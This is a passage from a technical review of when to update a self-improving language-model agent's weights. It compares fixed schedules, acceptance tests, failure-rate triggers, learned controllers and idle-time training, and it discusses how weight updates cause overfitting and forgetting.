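3. The agent tries a set of held-out tasks with the edited lessons. If its results don't improve, the system discards the edits and the round ends.
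4. If the edits pass, the system sorts the training tasks by whether the lessons helped.
5. It distils the helpful behaviour into the weights.
6. The new weights replace the old ones only if the agent passes a held-out test without any lessons in its context.

In the sorting step, the system compares three results from the same weights on each task: $r^0$ without lessons, $r^-$ with the old lessons and $r^+$ with the new ones. The old lessons count as helpful if $r^- > r^0$, and the new ones if $r^+ > r^0$.

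| Old lessons help | New lessons help | Label | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Newly useful | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Persistently useful | $\alpha$ |
| Yes | No | Regressive | 0 |
| No | No | Inactive | 0 |

The constant $\alpha$ controls how much persistently useful behaviour counts compared with newly useful behaviour.

Suppose the coding agent can fix a bug only if it runs the tests with the right setting. It fails without lessons and with the old lessons, which don't mention the setting, but succeeds with the new lessons, which do. The three results are 0, 0 and 1, so the behaviour is newly useful and gets full weight. If the model still needs the lesson in the next round, and both the old and new lessons now contain it, the results are 0, 1 and 1, and the behaviour is persistently useful. If an edit then accidentally drops the setting, the results are 0, 1 and 0, so the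 behaviour is regressive and the system doesn't train on it. Once the model uses the right setting without lessons, $r^0$ is 1 and no lesson can improve on it, so the task becomes inactive.

The inactive group also includes tasks where the agent succeeds without lessons but fails with the new ones, because the rule records only that the new lessons didn't help. The rule keeps the bad behaviour out of training, but it doesn't identify the harmful lesson, so the held-out test has to detect it.

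In the distillation step, the teacher reads the new lessons and the student doesn't. The system also estimates which tokens the lessons affect. At each position $t$ in attempt $i$, it measures the difference $d_{i,t}$ between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the lessons, and divides it by the average difference $\bar d_i$ for that attempt. Together with the weight $a_i$ from the table, this gives the token a training weight of

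$$a_i \, \frac{d_{i,t}}{\bar d_i}.$$

If the lessons change which command the agent chooses but hardly change the words around it, most of the training goes to the command. Reinforcement learning runs at the same time, using the results the agent gets without the lessons.

### The results on SearchQA

Gao and colleagues ran their main experiment for five rounds on SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, with Qwen3.5-4B as the agent. The edited lessons passed their test in rounds 1 and 4, and the system trained the model both times. In the other three rounds, the system rejected the edits and kept the existing lessons and weights.

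| Weights | Lessons in context | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 58.1 |
| Original | Final | 60.2 |
| Final | None | 61.3 |
| Final | Final | 62.4 |

Without the lessons in its prompt, the updated model was 3.2 points more accurate than the original, so it had learned something useful. Removing the lessons from the full system would lower accuracy by only 1.1 points. But an earlier version of the lessons had already brought the original model to 61.1%, and the full system scored 1.3 points higher than the best text alone. If each of the two updates used resources equivalent to 10 successes, the agent would need more than 1,500 tasks to make up for them, not counting any savings from shorter prompts.

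The gains over the untrained model were much larger on ALFWorld's household tasks, where success rose from 32.1% to 67.9%, and on the WebShop store, from 10.8% to 42.4%. But the best method that changed only text achieved most of these gains, scoring 64.8% on ALFWorld and 35.9% on WebShop.

Gao and colleagues ran most configurations only once, so differences of one or two points may be chance. The full system scores 62.4% on SearchQA in the main results but 63.6% in the ablation table, which shows how the system performs with parts removed, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In the same table, training the weights without evolving the lessons scores 62.8%, which is higher than the main result for the two combined. The two scores for the full system differ by 1.2 points, so it's hard to put much trust in the 1.1 points that the lessons seem to add.

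A bigger problem for many operators is the teacher, a fixed model with 27 billion parameters, almost seven times as many as the student. The student reached 61.2% when the teacher was given the lessons. Without them, the same teacher left the student at 56.3%, below its starting accuracy, so the gain didn't come from the larger model's general knowledge. A teacher of the student's own size didn't work either, leaving the student at 57.6% even with the lessons. An operator who already uses the strongest model available has no larger teacher, and this experiment gives little reason to expect the method to work without one.

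The most relevant evidence on waiting is a comparison of different training data. After the second round of training, accuracy without lessons was 55.2% when the system trained only on newly useful behaviour, 59.9% with only persistently useful behaviour, 58.9% with everything, and 63.0% with the two useful groups combined. So behaviour that had stayed useful through a revision of the lessons was better training material than newly useful behaviour, as we would expect if waiting helps. However, the best result doesn't depend on that history, because a task belongs to one of the two useful groups whenever the new lessons help, whether or not the old ones did. Gao and colleagues accept that the comparison supports selecting experience in general but doesn't isolate the value of tracking it across versions of the lessons.

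### How much an acceptance test can catch

Three of the five rounds ended without an update, so working in rounds doesn't have to mean changing the weights every round. But a small acceptance test is often wrong. Suppose an operator runs the old and new models on 200 held-out tasks. The new model solves 16 that the old one fails, fails 10 that the old one solves, and gets the same result on the other 174. That puts it ahead by 6 tasks, or 3 points, about the size of the gain on SearchQA. If the two models were equally good, the new one would still lead by at least this much about one time in six.

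A rule that accepts any improvement is weaker still. When 26 results differ, it would accept a useless change about 42% of the time, or about twice in five rounds. Experience Funnel also accepted changes in two of five rounds, so that count is no evidence that its lessons were good. Better evidence is that accuracy also rose on test questions that the system never used to decide what to accept.

Using four times as many test tasks halves the noise in a model's measured score. An operator who can afford 2,000 test runs a month could check ten updates on 200 tasks each, or one update on all 2,000. Training in rounds therefore lets the operator test each new model much more reliably for the same money. The operator also needs to replace some held-out tasks from time to time, because repeated selection on the same set favours changes that happen to suit it.

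### How long should a round be?

The experiments that vary the length of a round have mostly changed text or software around the model, not its weights. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* varied how often agents turned records into written procedures. On a combined score for task quality and communication, the agents earned 45.1 when they did this every 2 tasks, 49.4 every 5, 46.9 every 10 and 47.3 every 20. They scored 48.0 without any memory, so only the 5-task interval did better than not learning at all. The paper then used that interval in its main comparison, which includes the coding environment where the intervals were tested, so the interval's advantage there may be partly luck.

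In *Auto-Dreamer*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the best interval between rewrites of an agent's notes depends on the environment. In their system, one model writes notes after each session without looking at earlier notes. Every few sessions, a second model reads the recent notes, along with older ones that the agent has used recently, and replaces them with a new set. It can look up the original records while rewriting. Reinforcement learning trains this second model in advance, but the agent's weights stay fixed. In ScienceWorld's simulated laboratory, rewriting every 10 sessions worked better than every 1, 5 or 20. On ALFWorld, the interval mattered less, and rewriting every 5 sessions beat the usual 8 by 1.1 points.

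One of their examples shows a problem that can't be seen from a single session. The agent had to find the animals with the longest and shortest lifespans. One note from an earlier session listed the crocodile as the longest-lived, another listed the sea turtle, and a third contained an error about elephants. With these notes, the agent repeated an invalid command 16 times and failed. The second model replaced them with advice to compare the animals actually on the list, and the agent finished in three steps. But the same process can remove details that a later task needs. When the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp, the rewritten notes gave general advice about examining objects but left out the objects' locations, so the agent kept looking at the wrong desk.

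*SEAGym* (2026) kept total experience equal and varied how much went into each update. A language model edited the agent's harness after every 10, 20, 40 or 80 attempts, and only updates after every 20 brought large gains. With updates every 10 attempts, the harness accumulated narrow lessons and configuration problems. Even with updates every 20, success on the current batch fell to 1 task in 20 before the final edit repaired the harness and raised it to 10 in 20. With updates every 40, the editing model had only about 40% as much capacity to analyse each attempt as it had with updates every 20.

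Long intervals between updates may do less harm when an operator trains weights than they did in these experiments. A language model that edits text can read only so much at once, and Ye and colleagues suspect that this limit caused their poor result at 20 sessions. An operator who trains weights can process a large batch as thoroughly as a small one by using more computation.

There seems to be no published experiment that varies the interval between weight updates across an agent's tasks while keeping the experience and training method the same. The closest is by Wang and colleagues, who tested different training intervals within a single task. Their measure of how much of the training text was new was 0.42 at intervals of 1 and 2 steps, 0.56 at 5 and 0.58 at 10. This suggests that the benefit of waiting can level off quickly, though consecutive steps repeat each other far more than separate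 tasks do. Fallah and colleagues varied how long their system reused each example, which is a different question. Any recommendation to train an agent weekly rather than daily is therefore an extrapolation.

### Is a fixed schedule arbitrary?

Rounds at a fixed interval don't adjust to changes in the agent's work, so one may come too late after a change to the build system, or in a quiet month with nothing worth learning. Defenders of rounds can reply that the schedule only sets when to look for an update, and the operator adopts one only if it passes the acceptance test. With a schedule, the operator can also use computers when demand is low, and staff know when they will have to review a new model.

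Notes also limit the harm from bad timing. The agent can read a corrected note on the day the build system changes, without waiting for the next round of training. If a round adds the 1.3 points that Experience Funnel gained over the best text alone, running it 100 tasks late loses between one and two successes.

This defence fails when notes work badly. In experiments by Fallah and colleagues, where an attacker kept changing its methods, the best of the trained agents did 33 points better on unseen scenarios than the agent that kept feedback in its prompt. With a gap that large, delaying an update by 100 tasks could lose about 33 successes. An operator should therefore check how well the agent does with notes alone before choosing long rounds.

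Rejected rounds also take work. If a held-out test takes as much work as 200 ordinary tasks, three rejected rounds take as much as 600 and leave the agent unchanged. The operator could avoid much of that work with a measurement that took little work itself and showed beforehand which rounds were likely to fail.

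## The case for updating only when a measured signal calls for it

An operator who trains on a fixed schedule loses task successes to updates in quiet periods and still reacts late to sudden changes. Suppose a coding agent works in a stable repository for 12 weeks, and then the team changes its build system on a Tuesday. If the operator trains every Friday and each update results in 9 fewer successes, the agent loses 108 successes over the quiet weeks. After the change, it loses 0.3 successes per task, so at 20 tasks a day it loses another 18 by Friday. An operator who trained only after a clear rise in failures would avoid the first loss and part of the second.

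Many operators already record whether each task succeeded, so measuring a signal may take almost no extra work. It is harder to find a signal that predicts whether training would help.

### Detecting a change

In machine learning, concept drift is a change in the data a model receives or in the correct answers to it. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) surveys programs that look for drift in a model's errors. One of the best known, ADWIN (adaptive windowing), keeps a list of recent results. After each new result, it checks whether the list can be split into an older and a newer part whose error rates differ by more than chance could easily explain. If so, it signals drift. STEPD, described in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), compares a recent window of results with the overall record.

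These detectors need labels showing which answers were right, and *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) notes that such labels are costly. A repository's tests supply them cheaply, but many jobs have no similar check.

Detecting a change also doesn't show that training will be worthwhile. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) studied fraud detection on a set of 590,000 transactions. By the midpoint, 190 of the 428 input features had shifted, but the model's accuracy hadn't consistently fallen. An operator who retrained because of the shift would probably have gained nothing. Even a real rise in errors may only mean that the tasks have become harder. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis add that drift detectors don't account for the cost of retraining, so false alarms lead to unnecessary updates.

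Dasari compared three retraining rules on streams of 10,000 artificial examples that changed halfway through. Each rule could retrain a simple linear classifier at most 5, 10 or 20 times. One rule retrained at fixed intervals, another when the recent error rate crossed a threshold, and the third when the drift detector ADWIN signalled a change. The table gives accuracy after the change, in percent.

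| Rule | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| ADWIN | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never retrain | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

Retraining at a fixed interval won by a wide margin, except when the stream kept switching between two states. There it did worse than the error-threshold rule, but the difference could be chance. The error-threshold rule used about 70% of its retrainings before the change, because of noise. ADWIN triggered too few retrainings, using only 30% of those it was allowed under gradual change. At the setting in this test, ADWIN would need a difference of more than 70 percentage points between two sets of ten results, so an agent that handles a few tasks a day would wait a long time for a signal.

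These results are a serious problem for simple triggers, but the test favours the fixed interval. It didn't penalise retraining up to the limit, so a rule got no credit for retraining less than it was allowed to. When Mahadevan and Mathioudakis did penalise retraining, their threshold on estimated staleness did far better than a fixed interval on a stream where many changes didn't matter.

In Dasari's simulation, no retraining could start while another was in progress. When retraining took longer, the error-threshold rule's accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the forced waits stopped it from using up its allowance early. This suggests that an operator could get the same benefit by setting a minimum wait between updates.

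In a second version of the experiment, the classifier also took a small training step after every example. With these steps, no rule for when to retrain did meaningfully better than never retraining. This supports constant training where small steps are safe, but a linear classifier that receives the correct answer after each prediction is a much easier case than a language-model agent.

The choice of detector matters a great deal. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) found that one detector never fired on one dataset, so the model did no better than one that was never retrained. On another dataset, two detectors fired so often that they used more energy than regular retraining. But on each of the three datasets, at least one detector saved training energy without reducing accuracy. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a detector triggered half as many retrainings as a monthly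 schedule for a model that forecasts computing needs. The effect on accuracy was mixed, and for one machine monthly retraining was clearly better in most settings.

### Choosing which skills to train

*PEAM* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a trigger to decide when to update an agent's weights. The agent plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. A large model, GPT-4o, works out new tasks by writing code, and the system stores successful and corrected attempts. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters gradually takes over skills as the system trains them into it, with separate adapters for crafting, gathering and combat. If the smaller model fails, GPT-4o tries instead.

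The system scores each skill $s$ to decide whether it is worth internalising:

$$PV(s) = 0.4\,U_{\text{cost}}(s) + 0.3\,U_{\text{stab}}(s) - 0.2\,P_{\text{redun}}(s) - 0.1\,R_{\text{forget}}(s).$$

- $U_{\text{cost}}$ is the expected frequency of use multiplied by the length of the skill's code. Long, frequently used skills take up the most context, so internalising them saves the most.
- $U_{\text{stab}}$ is the skill's success rate, multiplied by one minus the variance of its success across situations.
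- $P_{\text{redun}}$ measures how closely its code resembles that of a skill already in the weights.
- $R_{\text{forget}}$ stands for the risk of forgetting. It is 1 if the weights already hold a skill from the same category, and 0 otherwise.

The last term soon stops affecting the ranking, because every candidate gets the same penalty once the system has internalised one skill from each category.

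When Guo and colleagues replaced the score with a simpler rule (at least 80% success and 15 retrievals), task success fell by 8.7 percentage points. That is a difference of only about three trials out of 33, so it is weak evidence for the exact formula.

### When the trigger fires

A skill must score in the top half of the candidates, and it must also have started to fail more often than before. The system compares the failure rate over the skill's latest $W$ uses, $\hat p_{\text{recent}}$, with its rate over a baseline of $B$ earlier uses, $\hat p_{\text{baseline}}$:

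$$Z(s) = \frac{\hat p_{\text{recent}} - \hat p_{\text{baseline}}}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{W}+\frac{1}{B}\right)}} > 1.645.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the failure rate over both windows together, and both windows contain 10 uses. If failures rise from 2 to 6, the combined rate is 8 in 20, or 0.4, and

$$Z = \frac{0.6 - 0.2}{\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.2}} \approx 1.83,$$

so the trigger fires. If failures rise from 2 to only 5, $Z$ is about 1.41 and nothing happens. The same formula gives the requirement for every other starting point.

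| Failures in the baseline 10 uses | Failures needed in the latest 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 6 or 7 | 10 |
| 8 or more | Cannot fire |

This rule is appealing because it compares each skill with its own past performance. A fixed limit, such as a 30% failure rate, would trigger constantly for difficult skills and almost never for easy ones, so the operator would have to adjust it whenever the mix of tasks changed.

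But windows of 10 are very small for this kind of test. Khan and Sadaoui describe a detector that switches to Fisher's exact test when either window has fewer than five failures or fewer than five successes. If failures rise from 2 to 6, Fisher's test gives a probability of about 8.5% that chance alone would produce a rise at least this large. At PEAM's 5% level, the rise would have to be from 2 to 7 to count as significant.

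### Does a rise in failures mean that training will help?

The trigger responds to changes in a skill's failure rate, but some of the skills that most need training fail at a constant rate. A skill that fails every time never sets off the trigger, and one that steadily fails half the time sets it off only by chance, even if the system has collected good corrections for it.

The trigger also has only a short time to fire. Suppose a skill's failure rate jumps from 20% to 60% and stays there, and the baseline is the 10 uses just before the latest 10. Ten uses after the jump, failures have risen from 2 in the baseline to 6 in the latest 10, and the trigger fires. Five uses later, half of the baseline comes from after the jump, so the expected comparison is 4 failures against 6 and $Z$ is only 0.89. If the skill's score is too low during that short time, the system misses the chance to fire the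 trigger, even though the skill is still failing.

A rise in the failure rate may also be temporary. A server outage could easily make a coding agent fail 6 times out of 10, which would trigger an update just when the latest attempts are least worth training on. Guo and colleagues ran into a related problem with navigation in Minecraft, where most failures occurred because the agent couldn't reach the terrain or material it needed, not because its code was wrong. These failures produced no usable corrections, so there was little to train on however high the failure rate rose.

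The score and the trigger also conflict, because the score favours skills that succeed consistently and the trigger requires more failures. If a skill's success rate falls from 80% to 60%, and its variance is that of a yes-or-no outcome, $U_{\text{stab}}$ falls from about 0.67 to 0.46. That lowers the total score by about 0.06, which could drop a borderline skill out of the top half just as the trigger fires. A skill that always works and appears in every session would save the most context, but it can't fire the trigger. The trigger therefore doesn't suit one of PEAM's aims, which is to stop retrieving skills the agent uses often.

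### PEAM's results

Guo and colleagues ran PEAM three times on each of 11 tasks, and it succeeded in 23 of the 33 trials (69.7%, 95% confidence interval 53.0% to 83.4%). VOYAGER, an agent that stores skills as code and retrieves them as needed, succeeded in 18 (54.5%, 38.0% to 70.1%). Guo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.018 for the paired comparison, but a net gain of five successes can't give a value below 0.063 in the exact two-sided version of that test. The evidence that PEAM succeeds more often is therefore weaker than the reported p-value implies.

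The savings are clearer. PEAM used about 4,600 tokens per task, compared with about 31,200 for VOYAGER. The typical time per call fell from 5.5 to 3.2 seconds. These figures don't include training, and the speed depends on the hardware. On a consumer graphics card, a compressed version of the smaller model took about 2,000 seconds per step.

PEAM lost none of its early crafting skills after training on gathering and then combat, while a single shared adapter lost 32.4% of its performance on them. We would expect this because training one of PEAM's adapters can't change another. The test didn't measure whether learning a new crafting skill damages an older one in the same adapter.

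Only one comparison isolates the timing rule, by testing the trigger against training after a fixed number of episodes. The trigger reached the same performance with 37% fewer rounds of training and shortened the delay before consolidation from 23 episodes to 7. This is direct evidence that a trigger can work better than a schedule when an agent trains its weights, but it comes from one game, and a different fixed interval might have done better.

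Guo and colleagues also tested whether the trigger works without adjustment when the mix of tasks changes. They divided stored attempts into a mostly crafting set and a mostly combat set, and applied the same settings to both. Seven of the ten highest-scoring skills were the same in both sets, a Jaccard overlap of 0.538. This result supports the way skills are scored, but it doesn't show whether the trigger starts updates at the right time.

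The trigger fired four times on data covering 80 skills. A test at the 5% level would give, on average, about four false alarms if run once on each of 80 unchanged skills. Requiring a score in the top half would remove about half of those false alarms, while checking the skills after every task would add more. So the count doesn't show that the trigger found real changes, and the evaluation didn't measure whether the agent improved more after those four alarms than at other times.

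### Training on uncertain tasks

A single task can trigger an update, without a run of failures. In *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model scores the tools it could use for a request. If the best tool's score isn't far enough above the second best, the model generates a similar practice example, trains an adapter on it, and answers the request. The system then discards the adapter.

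On a set of 294 requests, the model scored 66.4% without training, 72.4% when it trained on the 190 requests where it was uncertain, and 73.5% when it trained on all of them. Training only when uncertain therefore avoided 35% of the updates and lowered accuracy by about one point compared with training on everything. But training only on the confident requests also raised the score, to 70.1%. Because the weights reset after each request, the gains from the two groups should add up to the gain from training on everything. They add up to 9.8 points instead of 7.1, so these measurements are too noisy to show how well uncertainty identifies the useful updates.

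### Controllers that learn when to train

Instead of choosing a threshold, an operator can train a controller to decide. Lu and Kankanhalli (2026), in *Agentic-TTT*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to handle each request by answering directly, loading an adapter from an earlier request, or training a new one with any of five methods. It could also save a request until it had enough similar ones to train on. During training, the controller earned a reward of

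$$\Delta U - \lambda\,\Delta C,$$

where $\Delta U$ is the improvement over the original model's answer, $\Delta C$ is the extra computation and $\lambda$ sets the price of that computation. A small further penalty discouraged invalid actions.

The controller raised the average score from 25.6% to 51.0%. Over three evaluation runs, it corrected 141 wrong answers and made 7 right ones wrong. Asking the model to make these decisions without training it to do so gave an average score of 27.1%. With a larger model, asking without training lowered the score by 13.6 points, so an operator shouldn't assume that a capable model can already identify when it needs training.

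Penalizing computation made the controller more selective. Raising the penalty $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.4 increased the share of requests it answered directly from 11.8% to 39.8% and reduced the computation used for adaptation by 35.5%. With moderate penalties, the controller used about 30% less computation for adaptation and scored slightly higher than with no penalty, so some of the training had probably been useless or harmful.

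However, Lu and Kankanhalli deliberately chose requests that mostly benefited from training. A controller that trains too readily would do less damage on these requests than in ordinary work, where most requests may need no training. Controllers built on other models also made poor decisions in some areas. One based on Llama lowered the mathematics score by 10.5 points, and one based on GLM lowered the score on questions about long texts by 20 points.

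*Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents OMCE, which keeps learning after deployment but controls text memory and never changes the agent's weights. It uses a contextual bandit, a method that picks one action in each situation and learns only from the result of that action. Before each task, OMCE can use no memory, show the agent records of past cases, show it general guidance, or write new guidance from past cases.

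OMCE describes the retrieved memories with nine numbers, $x_t$, which cover their relevance, quality and mix of successes and failures. For each action $a$, it estimates coefficients $\hat\theta_a$ and predicts a reward of $x_t^\top \hat\theta_a$. It picks the action with the highest predicted reward after an exploration adjustment that favors rarely used actions. It then updates the coefficients for that action, giving older evidence less influence. These steps require no extra language-model calls.

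With GPT-5.2 as the agent, OMCE solved 64.8% of a set of software issues on the first attempt, compared with 55.0% for a version that used both kinds of memory and updated them after every task. On three other benchmarks, OMCE led by 2 to 4 points. The comparison uses the better of two versions of OMCE for each benchmark, which slightly favours OMCE. When the researchers stopped the controller from learning halfway through, success fell by 0.6 to 5.5 points.

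These results show that always updating can be worse than choosing when to update, at least with text. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they let agents choose whether to keep, delete or consolidate their records. The agents mostly kept the raw records and were twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate. But agents did equally well when they couldn't consolidate at all, so the benefit came from avoiding bad updates rather than from timing updates well.

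OMCE's method would be hard to apply to lasting weight updates. It rewards an action for its effect on the current task, while a weight update may need hundreds of tasks to produce a net benefit. A controller also needs many examples of each action. OMCE can get dozens in a day, but an operator who trains twice a month would have only 24 after a year, and each update would have affected the results of the next. Even with text instead of weights, OMCE needs quick feedback, and late or rare rewards make its estimates noisy.

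### Training while the user is away

Some systems measure when an update would be least disruptive. Putting new weights into a running agent briefly interrupts it, so MetaClaw, by Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MetaClaw*, waits until the user is away. It looks for three signs:

- The time falls within the user's usual sleeping hours.
- Nobody has touched the keyboard or mouse for 30 minutes.
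- The user's calendar shows a meeting.

Any of these signs can start training if the system has collected enough attempts. When the user returns, the system pauses training and saves its progress. Meanwhile, MetaClaw learns from failures by writing short instructions, called skills, which the agent can use immediately.

These instructions complicate the training. An attempt that failed because the agent lacked an instruction is poor evidence of how the agent will behave once it has that instruction. MetaClaw therefore discards all its saved training attempts whenever it adds new skills. This keeps the data current, but it can prevent training. If the system needs 50 attempts for an update and adds a skill after every 40, it will never train, however often the user is away.

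Xia and colleagues tested MetaClaw on 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays. On the first part of the test, the model Kimi-K2.5 scored 21.4% alone, 28.3% with written skills, and 40.6% with both skills and weight training. The share of file-editing tasks it completed without errors stayed at 2.0% with skills alone and rose to 16.5% with training. On the second part, the three scores were 21.1%, 26.9% and 39.6%. Weight training therefore added more than 12 points to written skills on each part, compared with the 2.2 points it added to text memory in Mirtaheri and colleagues' comparison.

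Xia and colleagues didn't compare training during idle time with training at other times, so their experiment doesn't test the scheduler. Training during idle time makes an update less disruptive, but it doesn't affect whether the update will help. If a user sleeps eight hours a night, the system can train every day, even in weeks when the agent has nothing to learn. An operator could combine the two conditions by scheduling an update when failures rise and running it overnight. An agent that serves users around the world may have no idle time.

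## How much updates overfit and damage earlier abilities

The four views disagree first about how much harm an update does. If updates are nearly harmless, an operator can train after every task and ignore the updates that achieve nothing. If an update often makes the agent lose an ability it already had, the operator needs a good reason for each one and may do better with text alone. The losses reported in studies from 2025 and 2026 range from none measurable to more than 38 points, mainly because the studies train in different ways and test for different kinds of damage.

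### Three kinds of harm

An agent overfits when it learns details of a few tasks that don't carry over to others. Suppose the package server is down while a coding agent gathers its experience, and every successful attempt downloads from a mirror at one address. Training makes the agent more likely to use that address, and it may keep doing so after the mirror has closed. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted such details in lessons that a language model had written about web searches. Among lessons that stayed close to a single attempt, 74.4% contained a specific web address or domain and 57.3% contained a number. Only 3.7% contained a reusable strategy, compared with 84.0% of lessons written as general principles.

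An agent can also lose abilities unrelated to the new tasks. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, by supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a larger model. Accuracy on the puzzle rose by 25.5 points, but average accuracy on other tasks, including general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, fell by 36.4 points. Every training answer was already correct, so a stricter filter for correctness wouldn't have helped.

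Finally, an agent can decline over many rounds of training on its own output. If a coding agent learns to skip its final check, the logs used for its next round of training will contain fewer checks. In an experiment by Chen, Yang and colleagues, accuracy on web-search questions rose from 16.6% to 21.0% after the first round, then fell to 18.7% and then 8.5%. An operator who tested the agent only after the first round would have counted the training as a success.

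### How training on one task damages another

The gradient of a task's loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training on task A moves the weights $\theta$ a small distance the other way, to $\theta - \eta g_A$, where $g_A$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small step, the loss on another task B changes by about

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B.$$

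The dot product $g_A \cdot g_B$ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Training on A lowers the loss on B if the dot product is positive, and raises it if the dot product is negative, because the gradients then point in opposing directions.

Even in a model with two weights, an update that helps one task can hurt another. Suppose the loss gradients are $g_A = (2, 1)$ for task A, database fixes, and $g_B = (-1, 1)$ for task B, date handling. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on A moves the weights by $(-0.2, -0.1)$. The loss on A changes by $-0.1 \times (4 + 1) = -0.5$, and the loss on B by $-0.1 \times (-2 + 1) = +0.1$. Lowering the second weight helps both tasks, but lowering the first helps database fixes and hurts date handling.

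Replay adds B's gradient to A's, which gives $(1, 2)$. A step at the same learning rate lowers the loss on A by 0.4 and the loss on B by 0.1. The agent makes a fifth less progress on databases, but date handling improves instead of getting worse.

Another option is to move the weights only in a direction that doesn't change the loss on B. A step of $(-0.15, -0.15)$ does this and lowers the loss on A by 0.45. But with only two weights, protecting one old ability leaves a single line to move along, and protecting a second one with a different gradient would leave none. A large model has billions of weights and so has far more directions to move in, though it also has many more abilities to protect.

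If the model has already mastered an ability, the gradient for that ability may be close to zero, because no small change to the weights would improve it. The first small step on a new task then does almost no harm to the old ability. But the step moves the weights away from the best point for that ability, and if training continues in the same direction, the gradients for the old ability and the new task start to oppose each other.

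This calculation does not depend on whether the training examples are correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves, for a simple classifier, that correct demonstrations can still cause forgetting if training also fits their style, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks.

### Three rounds of training on web searches

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested repeated rounds of training on Qwen3-4B, a small model that answered questions by searching the web and using other tools. In each round, the agent attempted questions from a set of 15,000, and a language model turned the attempts into written lessons. A teacher model that was given the lessons then trained a student model to answer without them. The next round started from the trained student.

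Lessons about single attempts helped the agent for one round, but then its accuracy fell below its original level. General principles helped for longer, presumably because they contained fewer web addresses and names to memorise. But they work only if the teacher follows them, and *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* found that agents consistently rely on raw experience but often disregard or misread condensed experience.

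The way the teacher received the lessons mattered even more. Global injection kept the same lessons in the teacher's context throughout an attempt, while step-wise injection used a language model to select the lessons relevant to each step. After three rounds of global injection, the agent answered 63.8% of questions without using any tools, which it never did with step-wise injection. According to the paper, global injection put advice about when to stop searching in the teacher's context from the start, so the student learned to stop before it had started searching.

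The researchers also varied whether the student or the teacher made the attempts used for training. In the on-policy version, the student made them and the teacher supplied better next-token probabilities. In the off-policy version, the teacher made them and the student learned to reproduce only the successful ones. The table gives percent accuracy on WebWalkerQA, a set of web-search questions. The original model scored 16.6%. All four versions used general principles written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4.

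| Lessons in the teacher's context | Attempts by | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lessons throughout | Teacher | 25.9 | 31.0 | 12.8 |
| Same lessons throughout | Student | 29.0 | 22.5 | 19.9 |
| Chosen at each step | Teacher | 30.6 | 30.7 | 33.1 |
| Chosen at each step | Student | 35.0 | 32.4 | 31.5 |

Choosing lessons at each step raised the final score by 20.3 points with the teacher's attempts and by 11.6 with the student's. It is less clear whether the teacher's attempts are better than the student's. The paper recommends the teacher's, but they gave the worst final result in the table when the lessons stayed the same throughout. When lessons were chosen at each step, the teacher's attempts finished only 1.6 points ahead here, though the lead was larger on GAIA, a harder set of questions (33.3% against 25.6%). The student's attempts hardly led to a collapse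 in that setting, as the agent lost 3.5 points from its best score and was still almost 15 points above the original model.

The comparison also changes more than one thing. The system discarded the teacher's failures but kept the student's, so part of the difference may come from that filtering. The paper also describes the teacher inconsistently. The main text says it was the student's own model with lessons in its context, while an appendix says that DeepSeek-V4 generated the teacher's attempts. If DeepSeek-V4 did, the student was copying a stronger model, which an operator who already runs the best available model can't do.

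An operator can get through three rounds without a collapse by using general lessons and matching them to each step. When the small model wrote and selected its own lessons, step-wise injection with the teacher's attempts gave 29.0%, 28.5% and 30.0% over the three rounds. But an operator who trains daily would finish three rounds in three days, and nobody tested later rounds.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

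In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using a 3-billion-parameter model. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with hardly any change on the benchmarks. Every gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a loss on them, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp loss.

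They explain the difference by how far the model's outputs move. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the trained one, the quantity that best predicted forgetting was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big],$$

averaged over questions $x$ from the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models.

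Many tasks have more than one correct answer, and reinforcement learning tends to settle on those the model already gives. Suppose a model gives correct answers in its own style 30% of the time, correct answers in a second style 1% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. In the idealised case covered by Shenfeld and colleagues' proof, reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and keeps the two styles in the ratio 30 to 1. The proof uses the KL divergence of the new model from the old, which here is $-\ln 0.31$, or about 1.17. Supervised training on demonstrations in the second style could also reach perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.61.

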